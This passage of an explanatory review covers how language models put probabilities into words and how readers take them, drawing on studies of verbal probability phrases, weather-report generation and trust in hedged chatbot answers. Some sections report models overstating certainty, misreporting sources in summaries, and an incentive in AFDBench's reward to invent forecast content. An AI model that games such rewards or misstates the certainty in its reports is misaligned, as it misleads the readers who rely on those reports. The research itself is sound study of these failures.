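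A separate check compared the likelihood phrases with published ranges, including the IPCC's. GPT-5.4's phrases were on average 8 points from the middle of the range, only about 2 points more than the strict IPCC speaker's would be on the same ten modes. That speaker would be about 6 points off because 65% and 35% both count as "about as likely as not". Seven of the other models had average errors of 24 to 41 points, so their low scores do reflect poor word choices.

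The certainty scores are harder to interpret because all the distributions were fairly narrow. Their standard deviations ran from 0.7 to 7.0 percentage points, compared with 29 for a flat distribution. The analysts' range for the ceasefire, 55% to 80%, implies a standard deviation of roughly 7 points if it covers nearly all of a bell curve, so that forecast would have been among the least certain in the test. "Completely uncertain" arguably didn't describe any of the distributions, and a person might reasonably call them all "somewhat certain" and score zero.

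Scoring certainty by *k* causes another problem, because the spread also depends on the mode. With a mode of 5% and a *k* of 50, the standard deviation is 3.5 points. With a mode of 45% and a *k* of 150, it is 4.0 points. A model that judges certainty by the spread ranks the first prediction as more certain, which counts as an error because its *k* is lower. Scoring certainty by variance instead raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.33 to 0.54. Both scores are still well below the models' likelihood scores.

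The wording of the instructions may also have contributed to the models' errors. All ten versions referred to the uncertainty of "the event", or of whether it would occur, which could mean likelihood instead of confidence in the estimate. The flood request specified uncertainty in the predicted risk, but a model could still have interpreted it as a question about likelihood. The experiment gives good reason not to trust a model's "somewhat certain", but it probably exaggerates how badly the models did.

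### From the word back to a number

A month later, in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) reported testing the opposite direction, from words to numbers, on 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They presented 11 words and phrases one at a time, without a surrounding sentence, and asked each model ten times for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 human studies.

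The models put the words in the same order as people did, and their estimates matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The models' estimates also differed from one another most for this word, which fits its two ordinary uses. For most of the remaining words, the models gave somewhat higher probabilities than people did.

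Petridis and colleagues also added the readings of opposite words and subtracted 100:

gap = reading of the word + reading of its opposite − 100.

If "likely" means 80% and "unlikely" means 20%, the two add up to 100% and the gap is zero. People's readings of the two words added up to only 85%, a gap of −15, while the models' readings added up to about 96%. The models' total is therefore about 11 points higher, or between 5 and 6 points per word if the shift is equal. Petridis and colleagues found borderline evidence that the shift is about 2 points larger for negative words.

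They infer that a reader will take "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model uses it for. A patient could then worry too little about a side effect described as "unlikely". But the average loss would be small, because a gap of 6 points adds 0.06², or 0.0036, to the expected Brier score. In the survey by Wintle's team, readers' estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 points, which adds about 0.044, or twelve times as much.

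In a second version of the test, the models also had to explain their numbers. Their answers became more repeatable but no closer to the human averages, and sometimes the explanation led a model to a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 nano, a small version of GPT-5.4, reversed the scale in one answer and gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. When asked about "almost certain", another small model, gpt-oss-20b, instead estimated how often people would type a request with such strange punctuation, and answered 1%.

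### The round trip

A model that writes "likely" for 70% should read "likely" as something near 70%. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number *x* and asked for a word, then asked the same model, in a separate request, what number the word represented. If the second number is *x̂*, the average error over *N* trials is

(1/*N*) Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ|.

Each model made 150 round trips, from 30 randomly drawn numbers used five times each.

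Two baselines help to interpret the result. A model that ignored its input and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points. Even a perfectly consistent model has some error if it returns only a few different numbers. This error is lowest when the numbers are in the middle of equal bands that together cover the scale from 0 to 100. A random number in a band is on average a quarter of the band's width from the middle, so the lowest possible average error is 25 points divided by the number of bands. A model with only the seven American intelligence terms would have an average error of at least 3.6 points.

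| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
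| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The last three models in the table, and Qwen-14B at 26.3, did worse than a model that always answered 50. To see whether their answers carried any information, the researchers shuffled the pairing of each model's starting and returned numbers 5,000 times and compared the errors with those of the real pairs. Mistral-7B's errors were not reliably smaller for the real pairs. Gemma 4 8B was inconsistent at the first step, averaging about three different words in five attempts at the same number. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same developer, but with two or three sizes per family this is only suggestive.

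The round trip tests whether a model uses probability words consistently, which matters when one copy of the model writes a summary and another reads it. It does not test whether the model uses those words as people do. A model that called a 20% chance "likely" and then read "likely" as 20% would have no error.

### Whether the words are too strong or too weak

The two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other, mostly because they used different models and tasks and treated different meanings as correct. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the models' phrases with published ranges and found that all nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, so a reader who knew the ranges would infer too high a probability. Petridis and colleagues imply that readers will infer too low a probability.

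GPT-5.4 overstated likelihood by an average of only 1 point, so almost all the overstatement came from the other, mostly much smaller models. Small models also had the largest round-trip errors. Calling a model's "likely" too strong or too weak makes little sense when the same model converts the word back to a different number.

The studies also used different tasks. In one, the models had to pick the nearest of seven phrases, and in the other they read a single word and could answer with any number. Petridis and colleagues did not show the models' words to human readers. Their warning depends on the assumption that a model uses "unlikely" for the same probabilities when writing as when reading. The round trip supports that assumption fairly well for the leading models but not for the smallest ones.

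The choice of norm matters most for good models. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what ten probability terms mean in medicine. They compared the answers with averages from a review of human studies, and those averages can be set beside other meanings of the same words:

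| Whose meaning | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Four chatbots, March 2025 | 19% | 69% |
| Patients and others in health studies | 18% | 72% |
| Wintle's survey, words alone | 22% | 75% |
| Middle of the American intelligence band | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Middle of the IPCC band | 16.5% | 83% |

If a model writes "likely" for a 75% chance, the word is 8 points too strong by the middle of the IPCC band, 3 points too weak by the health studies, and exactly right by Wintle's average. The readings in Wintle's survey add up to 97%, close to the 96% that Petridis and colleagues found for models. The models' upward shift may therefore have more to do with the older human studies than with the models. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's readings may have changed since those studies.

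A chatbot can misinterpret a word even when it agrees with ordinary readers, because some words have official definitions. In European Commission guidance on medicines, a "common" side effect is one that affects 1% to 10% of patients. People in the health studies took the word to mean 59% on average, and the four chatbots' averages ranged from 16.5% to 65.5%. If a patient asks what "common" means on a European leaflet, the correct answer is the official range. When asked ordinary questions, ChatGPT-4o gave no number at all 93.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31% of the time. Omissions were more frequent when the condition was serious or the patient sounded anxious.

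An earlier experiment suggests that readers also take a model's words to be less extreme than the model does. Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, set up a game in which a player receives a phrase and has to guess the probability that the sender had in mind. GPT-4 agreed with the human players at least as well as they agreed with one another. But across 23 phrases in a medical setting, the typical person's reading was roughly

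11 + 0.825 × GPT-4's reading.

By that formula, people would take a phrase to which GPT-4 assigned 90% to mean about 86%, and one to which it assigned 10% to mean about 20%. People similarly adjust forecasts they receive from other people towards the middle.

If a leading model describes the 70% ceasefire forecast as "likely", readers' average interpretation should be within a few points of 70%, but the word can do little to reduce the spread of interpretations around that average.

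### How the sentence changes the word

Most of this evidence concerns words on their own or in neutral requests. Tang and colleagues put 17 expressions into short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama 2 and Baidu's ERNIE-4 how probable the event was. Their results therefore describe the models of 2023. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from those of 123 human survey respondents for 12 of the 17 expressions. The medians differed by 15 points for "likely" and were equal for "almost certain". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), an article about the journal version of the study, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% while a reader takes it to mean 65%. A gap that large would add 0.0225 to the expected Brier score, but newer models may not have one.

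Kejriwal also writes that changing "he" to "she" in a prompt often made the estimates more rigid, but the figures in the 2024 preprint give this little support. When the sentences were about a particular man or woman, as in "She probably takes the bus to work", the GPT models' answers varied less than people's, and for several expressions they were all the same number. But the difference between "he" and "she" was not statistically significant at the usual level for any expression. With only ten sentences for each, the test could have missed a small effect.

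Switching to Chinese had a clearer effect. The medians for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT models. For "we doubt" they moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4, and ERNIE-4 also differed from the English-speaking respondents by 40 points. The translation may be the cause, since all three models showed such large differences on the same phrase. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", 怀疑, can also mean "suspect", so "we doubt they will launch first" might become something close to "we suspect they will". If so, a model could reverse a forecast's meaning when translating it, even though it understands both languages.

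A model's own estimate of how likely a claim is can also affect how it interprets someone else's statement about that claim. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem, Kelly and colleagues gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought rain was. The models were from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3. When nobody could know whether the statement was true, seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did.

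The researchers then used general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. The question was only what the speaker believes, so whether a statement was true should not have affected the answer. But the six best models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible" the difference was 49.5 points. That word fits such a wide range of probabilities that a model can easily substitute its own estimate for the speaker's. The bias appeared again in nine of the ten models when the researchers tried 400 more statements.

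In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two nearly identical passages. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and in the other, "probable" that early vaccination increases the risk of autism. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the first and that a study "suggests" a "possible link" in the second. The weaker headline would give readers a wrong idea of what the scientists in the passage said, though it can be defended because the vaccine claim is false and a confident headline could do harm. A better summary would report that the scientists called the link probable and add that the wider evidence contradicts them.

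These two headlines came from one model, so they illustrate the bias but don't measure it. The same bias could distort a forecast. If a model's training data suggest that ceasefires in a region never last, the model might change an analyst's "likely" to "possible", and readers of the summary couldn't tell that the doubt came from the model.

### A dictionary for one model

When a model expresses doubt about its own answers, its record of right and wrong answers is another way to find out what its words mean. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed VOCAL, a method that builds a separate dictionary of uncertainty phrases for each model. They had models include these phrases in their answers to questions in mathematics, science and medicine, and recorded which answers were right. VOCAL then gives each phrase a value *c* between 0 and 1, choosing the values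 that best predict which answers are right.

For each answer, let *z* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer contains one phrase, VOCAL's penalty is

−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*).

Suppose a model uses "almost certain" in *n* answers and *s* of them are right. The total penalty is lowest when *c* = *s*/*n*, so if 30 of 40 such answers are right, "almost certain" gets a value of 0.75. When an answer contains several such phrases, VOCAL averages their values.

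Some phrases are too rare for a reliable count, so VOCAL adds a second penalty that pulls similar phrases towards similar values. By default, it measures similarity by how many three-item sequences two phrases share. If those items are letters, this is risky, because "likely" and "unlikely" have opposite meanings but share four of the six distinct sequences found in the two words.

Duan and colleagues scored the values by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 0.41 with a table of human meanings, which is worse than guessing, and about 0.6 with VOCAL. On science questions, VOCAL reached 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B. It often did about as well as methods that need several answers to the same question, although it needs only one. These scores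 are moderate, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

In the published dictionary for GPT-4o, "very likely" has a value of 0.355, compared with 0.853 in the human table, and "likely" has a value of 0. These values look like ranks or rescaled scores, because they are all multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. The 0 therefore probably doesn't mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it wrote "likely". The values are better evidence of the order in which GPT-4o's phrases predicted right answers, though even that order is strange, since "very likely" came below "I think".

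A private dictionary is useful to a program that decides which answers to send to a human checker, because the program can look up how often the model's "very likely" answers have been right. A reader sees only the words and gives them their ordinary meaning. Even a reader who had the dictionary would need to know which model wrote the sentence and whether the entry held for the subject. A model's record on school science is weak evidence of how often its "likely" would come true for ceasefires. When Duan and colleagues applied one model's dictionary to another's answers to the science questions, the scores stayed between 0.60 and 0.72, so models share some habits, but too few for one dictionary to work for all of them.

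Friedman's overconfident officials present a similar problem. A colleague who knew their record could discount their next 90%, but a newcomer would take it at face value. A model's developer can discount the answer before anyone reads it, by using the dictionary to estimate the probability and then writing that number or a word people associate with it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* takes its hedges from human averages for this reason. None of this is necessary for the analysts' 70%, because the model already has the number and can print it.

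## What happens when a model writes the whole report

When a language model writes a whole report from a table of forecasts, it chooses which numbers to mention, how to order them and what explanation to give. Any of these choices can distort the uncertainty, even if the model uses every probability word correctly. Older programs made these choices one at a time, so it is easier to see where those programs lost information.

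### A forecast written by rules

Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005), in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, describe SumTime-Mousam, a program that turned tables of predicted weather into marine forecasts. Reiter, in *NLG Evaluation*, shows one of its wind tables, which has a row for every three hours from 6 a.m. to midnight. The wind starts at 18 knots from the south-south-west and ends at 6 knots from no steady direction. The program wrote:

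"SSW 16-20 GRADUALLY BACKING SSE THEN BECOMING VARIABLE 10 OR LESS BY MIDNIGHT"

A rule-based program gets from the table to the text in four steps:

1. It selects the data. This forecast keeps the start, the turn to the south-south-east and the end, and drops the gusts and the three rows with a southerly wind.
2. It puts the selected facts in order, in this case by time.
3. It chooses words. Sailors call an anticlockwise turn "backing", and 00:00 becomes "by midnight".
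4. It builds sentences, using grammar rules for the clipped style of marine forecasts.

The biggest loss here comes from leaving out the early drop in wind speed. The table has the wind down to 12 knots by 6 p.m., but a reader could think it stays at 16 to 20 knots until late evening. Three professional forecasters who described the same table also left out the drop. The range "16-20" can also mislead. The table gives only one speed for each time, so the range seems to be a conventional way of writing 18, not an estimate of how far the wind might differ from it.

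The researchers concentrated on word choice. When they compared forecasters' texts with the underlying data, they found that forecasters preferred different words and meant different things by the same word. According to Arria's *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, a blog post by one of SumTime's builders, "by evening" could mean 6 p.m., 9 p.m. or midnight, but almost everyone took "by midnight" to mean 00:00. The program therefore avoided words that people interpreted differently and always used the same word for the same data.

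To test the result, the researchers recruited about 72 regular users of marine forecasts and showed them pairs of texts for five sets of weather data. Some texts were by forecasters, some were by SumTime, and some were hybrids that put the forecaster's content in SumTime's words. Of the readers who compared a hybrid with the forecaster's own text, 51% found the hybrid easier to read and 17% preferred the forecaster's. Only the wording differed, so this is good evidence that consistent wording helped. When SumTime also chose the content, its lead in readability shrank to 41% against 36%, but more readers still thought its text was more appropriate (43% against 27%).

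These were preferences, and a preferred text may not be the most useful one. Reiter reports that 35 medical staff choosing treatments for premature babies did best with summaries written by people but preferred graphs.

A language model makes all four choices together as it writes, so a developer can't inspect them separately. Reiter's textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2025) recommends that developers who use language models still think through the older steps. For example, a summary of sensor data has to leave out noise. Many models do this badly, so a separate program might need to remove the noise first. Similarly, before the model starts to write, a separate program could pick out the probabilities that a report must include.

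### Decisions from text, graphs or both

SumTime's wind table contained no probabilities. In *Data-to-Text Generation Improves Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser point out that most such programs treated their data as certain. They tested text generated from uncertain forecasts, first in a 2016 conference paper, *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, and then in this longer article.

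In the study, 442 adults recruited through social media played a game in which they sent an ice-cream seller out to work. In each of four weeks, players used temperature forecasts to choose between two places, then picked the three of four shifts with the least chance of rain. They also said how confident they were in each choice. The game drew the weather at random from the forecast probabilities and paid players according to the outcome and their confidence.

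Some players saw only graphs, some saw only text, and some saw both. Two rule-based programs generated the text. One followed World Meteorological Organization guidelines and turned a 30% chance of rain into "rain being possible - less likely than not". The other imitated television forecasters and produced "Mainly dry with sunny spells".

| What players saw | Average winnings | Average confidence |
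|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 81.15 | 78.5% |
| Text only | 101.33 | 66.0% |
| Graphs and text | 117.51 | 83.7% |

Compared with players who had only graphs, players who had only text won about 25% more, and players who had both won about 45% more. The difference between text alone and text with graphs was not statistically significant. Text made players less confident but improved their decisions, so their confidence would have been a poor basis for choosing a format. Women gained the most, winning 87% more with text than with graphs.

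The two kinds of text did not differ significantly in winnings, although "Mainly dry with sunny spells" contains no probability. Leaving out the probability could still do harm in other decisions. A player picking the driest three shifts of four only needs to rank them, and "mainly dry" can be enough for that, but someone deciding whether to pay for a marquee needs to know how likely rain is. Readers could also take "mainly dry" to mean that it will certainly rain for a small part of the day, the "percent of the time" misreading that Gigerenzer's team found across Europe.

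### What AFDBench measures

The US National Weather Service's Area Forecast Discussions are a harder test. Forecasters use them to explain the reasoning behind their forecasts and, often, how confident they are. For *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) collected 7,732 discussions issued by 13 offices between January and April 2026, and paired each with a forecast from WeatherNext 2, Google's AI weather model. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write the discussions and tested it on 1,033 from two offices excluded from the training data.

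Training on the human discussions alone changed none of the scores, possibly because of a technical mismatch between training and testing. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four versions of each discussion and became more likely to write like those that scored above the group's average. The scores came from fixed rules rather than a reward model trained on people's choices, so any preference people have for confident prose could not directly affect the scores.

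| Reward | How a discussion earns it |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 point if any temperature in the text is within 3°F of the forecast, 0.5 if within 10°F, otherwise 0.1 |
| Weather pattern | 0.4 for the forecast wind direction, 0.3 for correctly identifying high or low pressure, 0.3 for correctly describing the air mass as warm or cold |
| Format and vocabulary | 0.3 for section markers, 0.2 for a short-term heading, 0.1 each for long-term and aviation sections, up to 0.3 for professional terms |

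The temperature reward was at its maximum from the first step, and the weather-pattern reward stayed near 0.8. Only the format reward clearly rose, from 0.12 to 0.30. The format reward includes points for a long-term section, but the input covers a single six-hour period, so the model has an incentive to invent that section's content.

Three metrics then assessed the finished discussions:

- Style-Align looks for 11 words, such as "trough", "ridge" and "vorticity", and gives the share of those in the forecaster's text that also appear in the model's. It rose from 0.318 to 0.619. It doesn't check whether the model used the words correctly, and none of them expresses probability or confidence.
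- Input-Grounding averages three checks: whether some number in the text is close to the forecast temperature, whether the wind direction appears, and whether high or low pressure is right. It rose from 0.881 to 0.940, but these checks closely resemble the rewards the model had trained on.
- Met-Align is the share of two- and three-digit numbers in the forecaster's text that also appear in the model's. It stayed at about 14%, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the short input, since forecasters write about several days.

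The input also includes ensemble spread, the disagreement among forecast runs, but no reward or metric measures whether the text conveys it. If the forecast is 68°F and the runs range from 60°F to 76°F, "Highs near 68" earns the full temperature reward, as it would if the runs ranged only from 67°F to 69°F. "Highs between 60 and 76" earns half, because neither number is within 3°F of 68. Text that gave both 68 and the range would earn the same reward as "Highs near 68".

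This is a gap in measurement and does not prove that the model is overconfident. The trained model has seen thousands of discussions by forecasters and may describe the spread well, or it may ignore the spread. No forecasters assessed its reports, and automatic scores are a weak substitute. Reiter and Belz, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, compared several such scores with people's judgements of computer-written weather forecasts. The best score tracked people's ratings of clarity, but none tracked their ratings of accuracy.

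### Comparing a report with a forecaster's

*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a report conveys uncertainty. The model examines weather data with software tools and writes a report of about 300 words on the whole mainland United States. A second language model judges it against the National Weather Service's report for the same date. Half of the scoring method is a rubric with six criteria. The sixth covers invented timings and numbers, and whether the report matches the confidence of the Weather Service's, with "possible", "expected" and "likely" as examples.

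The other half breaks both reports into separate claims. The judge decides whether the forecasters' report supports or refutes each of the model's claims or is neutral, then checks the forecasters' claims against the model's report in the same way:

precision = supported claims / (supported + refuted claims)

recall = forecasters' claims that the model's report supports / all the forecasters' claims

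The claim score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Neutral claims do not count towards precision. In the published example, the judge found four supported claims, one refuted and four neutral, so precision was 4/5, or 0.8, although the forecasters' report supported fewer than half of the claims.

A claim only has to agree "directionally" to count as supported, so this half of the score can miss a change in certainty. In the same example, the forecasters wrote that cooler air "could lead to light snow" in the northern Rockies and Plains. The model wrote that the cooler air "will" allow snow showers in the northern Rockies, and all three judge models marked the claim as supported.

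The sixth criterion could catch such a change, but it has little weight. The rubric made up 54% to 71% of the quality score during training, so each of the six criteria accounted for about 9% to 12%. Matching the original's confidence is only part of the sixth. The larger trained model's average score rose from 0.506 to 0.571, ahead of GPT-5.6-Luna at 0.556. The researchers report the rubric only as an average, so it isn't clear whether the model became better at matching the forecasters' confidence.

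The model's data make that task harder. Its forecasting tool returns the weather that actually followed, so that the researchers could test the writing separately from forecast errors. The forecasters wrote "could" because they did not know the outcome, but the model has no evidence of how uncertain they were. The judgements are also inconsistent. When three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims, any two of them agreed on only 46% to 57%.

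### Putting the uncertainty in the input

A model can only guess at uncertainty that its input leaves out. *Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model hourly, six-hourly and daily tables with a single value for each quantity. The model wrote a summary, a "proof" that pointed to patterns in the tables, a few keywords and any warnings.

For Da Nang in Vietnam, the tables gave a forecast of 130.8 mm of rain on 23 October. The model wrote "over 130 mm recorded", as if the rain had already fallen. It called a weather front or tropical disturbance the "likely" cause, but didn't tell readers that the rain itself was uncertain.

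The proof does not solve this problem, because it refers back to the same single values. It can show that the report matches the table, but not how likely the table is to be right. It can even miss a contradiction, as when the model described temperatures in Manila that were slightly below the October average as a "mild warm anomaly". Sukhorukov and colleagues plan to add the spread of forecasts to the tables and to attach probabilities to keywords, for example "heavy_rain [40–60%]".

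Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, proposes giving a language model three numbers instead of a large table. They come from possibility theory, which rates how compatible each outcome is with the evidence, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully compatible). The ratings need not add up to 1. The model would receive an outcome's possibility and two other numbers:

ignorance = 1 − the highest possibility given to any outcome

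conditional necessity = 1 − (highest possibility among the other outcomes / highest possibility overall)

In one example, a forecasting system rates six levels of storm risk. "Moderate" has the highest possibility, 0.75, and "enhanced" is second with 0.20. Ignorance is 0.25, and the conditional necessity of "moderate" is 1 − 0.20/0.75, or 0.73, so "moderate" is well ahead of the other levels. In another example, the top two categories are tied with a possibility of 0.5, so ignorance is 0.5 and conditional necessity is 0.

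Ignorance roughly corresponds to low confidence in the estimate, and few of the other inputs include anything like it. Lawson's rule for converting possibilities into probabilities turns this possibility of 0.75 into a 45% probability and leaves 25% unassigned, so a language model that wrote "a 75% chance" would seriously exaggerate the risk. Most of the five numbers Lawson's method uses to score a forecast afterwards can't go into the report, because they depend on the outcome.

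Lawson tested the scoring method on 800 days of synthetic data but did not test any text generated from the three numbers. A shorter input may help a model find the uncertainty, but the models Cerda-Mardini's team tested expressed it poorly even when given the summary figures.

### A paragraph and its losses

An invented forecast for a harbour shows how a fluent paragraph can lose information.

| Event on Saturday | Period | Probability |
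|---|---|---|
| Measurable rain | Noon to 6 p.m. | 70% |
| Gusts above 45 mph | 6 p.m. to midnight | 40% |
| Both the rain and the gusts | Noon to midnight | 35% |
| High pressure builds in time and the storm stays at sea | By midnight | 85% |
| High pressure builds too late and the storm floods the quay | By midnight | 15% |

A writer might turn this into:

"Rain and strong gusts are likely (A) at the harbour on Saturday (B) as a storm moves up the coast. High pressure building from the west will push the storm out to sea (C), so the town will miss the worst of the weather (D)."

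| Mark | Loss |
|---|---|
| A | The sentence merges two events with different probabilities |
| B | It does not give the period for either event |
| C | A causal story makes one outcome seem settled |
| D | The 15% chance of a flood has disappeared |

"Likely" suits the rain but not the gusts, which have a 40% chance. A reader who puts the chance of both at 70%, when it is 35%, adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to their expected Brier score. Giving the separate probabilities, 70% and 40%, would not fully solve this, because the chance of both could still be anywhere from 10% to 40%. A writer who wants to mention the combination needs the table's third row.

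"On Saturday" omits that the rain is forecast for the afternoon and the gusts for the evening. Someone with a boat race at 2 p.m. might cancel it because of gusts that the table shows only after 6 p.m.

The sentence about high pressure explains why the storm should stay at sea, but in 15% of cases the high pressure builds too late. Writing that the storm should stay at sea if the high pressure builds in time would tell readers what to watch for. Using "will" instead gives them a reason to stop considering the flood.

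A reader who concludes that the quay cannot flood adds only 0.15², or 0.0225, to the expected score. But for the harbourmaster deciding whether to move the boats, this could be the most harmful of the four losses.

AFDBench's rewards would not penalise any of these losses directly. The method used for Zephyrus-R1 would count the missing flood against recall if the forecasters' report mentioned it, and its sixth criterion might catch the unjustified "will". A more direct test would be to hide the probabilities, have people fill them in from the paragraph alone, and compare their answers with the originals row by row. A blank or a wild guess in the last row would show that the paragraph had left out the flood.

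## How readers respond to a model's expressions of doubt

In experiments on chatbots' answers, people tended to trust a sentence with no hedge about as much as one that claimed certainty. A report that leaves out a 15% chance of flooding may therefore do harm by leading many readers to conclude that the quay is safe. However, these experiments mostly used factual questions, not forecasts.

### The Marvin experiments

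Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 Americans to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI assistant called Marvin. The questions were about capital cities that few people know, such as Palau's. Participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

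Players relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty or was a plain statement, such as "The answer is". When the reply contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Some players relied on phrases between certainty and doubt much more than others did.

Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds for points. In each round they saw Marvin's whole answer, made their choice and learned the result. Relying on a right answer earned one point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Half the answers were wrong, so a player who made the same choice every time would finish on zero. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, relying on it earns on average

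*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

so it pays to rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

In the first group's game, Marvin always sounded certain when right and always hedged when wrong, and players made the correct choice 97% of the time. In the first 20 rounds of the second game, Marvin sounded certain in five wrong answers. In the first 20 rounds of the third, Marvin hedged in five right answers. Marvin's wording was reliable in the last 30 rounds of both games.

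| Early errors | Correct choices, first 20 rounds | Correct choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers that sounded certain | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

In the early rounds of the overconfident game, players accepted 81% of Marvin's certain-sounding answers, but only 66% were right. From this, Zhou and colleagues conclude that players relied on Marvin too much. But under the game's scoring, an answer with a 66% chance of being right is always worth accepting, and players who didn't know the capitals couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

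The later rounds are better evidence of harm. Players who had seen the five overconfident errors still did worse after Marvin's wording became reliable. The hedged answers in these rounds were all wrong, and these players accepted 9% of them, compared with 3% among players who had not seen such errors. That difference is too small to explain their score of 86%, so they were probably also rejecting right answers that sounded certain. Hedged right answers did no such lasting damage, perhaps because there was no penalty for looking up a right answer.

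With so few players in each game, the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also dropped the worst-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who were clicking at random. This probably also excluded some who had tried to use the hedges and failed, so the 97% may be too high.

### What a missing hedge tells the reader

Trusting an unhedged sentence makes sense if the speaker is careful, because a careful speaker with doubts would have mentioned them.

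Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, and hedges 80% of her wrong answers but only 10% of her right ones. The share of her unhedged answers that are right is then

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 95%.

Language models hedge much less selectively. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" left out Geronimo's name. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a model with those habits is right 80% of the time, its unhedged answers are right

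(0.8 × 0.889) / (0.8 × 0.889 + 0.2 × 0.753) = 83%

of the time. The missing hedge should therefore raise a reader's confidence by only three points. A reader who treats the model like the careful adviser, and believes 95%, adds about 0.015 to the expected Brier score.

In the test, 40% of the unhedged answers were wrong. That figure is high partly because some questions were incomplete, and the models rarely pointed this out. They hedged their wrong answers about equally often whether or not the question was complete. The raters did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, so some of the answers labeled unhedged contained those words.

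### What the model's confidence is and what readers think it is

A model's token probabilities often reflect uncertainty that its text doesn't express. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those probabilities with the judgments of 301 Americans. Each participant read 40 answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

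When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how likely the multiple-choice answers were to be right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, a model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers chose questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so the test had more doubtful answers than ordinary use would, and people may overestimate less in practice.

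In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. Readers' estimates rose with each step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated than with the ordinary explanations, and readers were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

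This is good evidence that readers can use a hedge that tracks the model's confidence, but it comes from a simulation. Nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording was consistently reliable. The Marvin players who used such a system got better at using the wording within about 20 rounds, so the real benefit might be larger than the simulated one.

Longer explanations also made readers more confident. Readers trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only a statement of confidence. The extra words did not help them spot errors. Their estimates favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance. The length of an answer may therefore weaken the effect of a hedge at its start.

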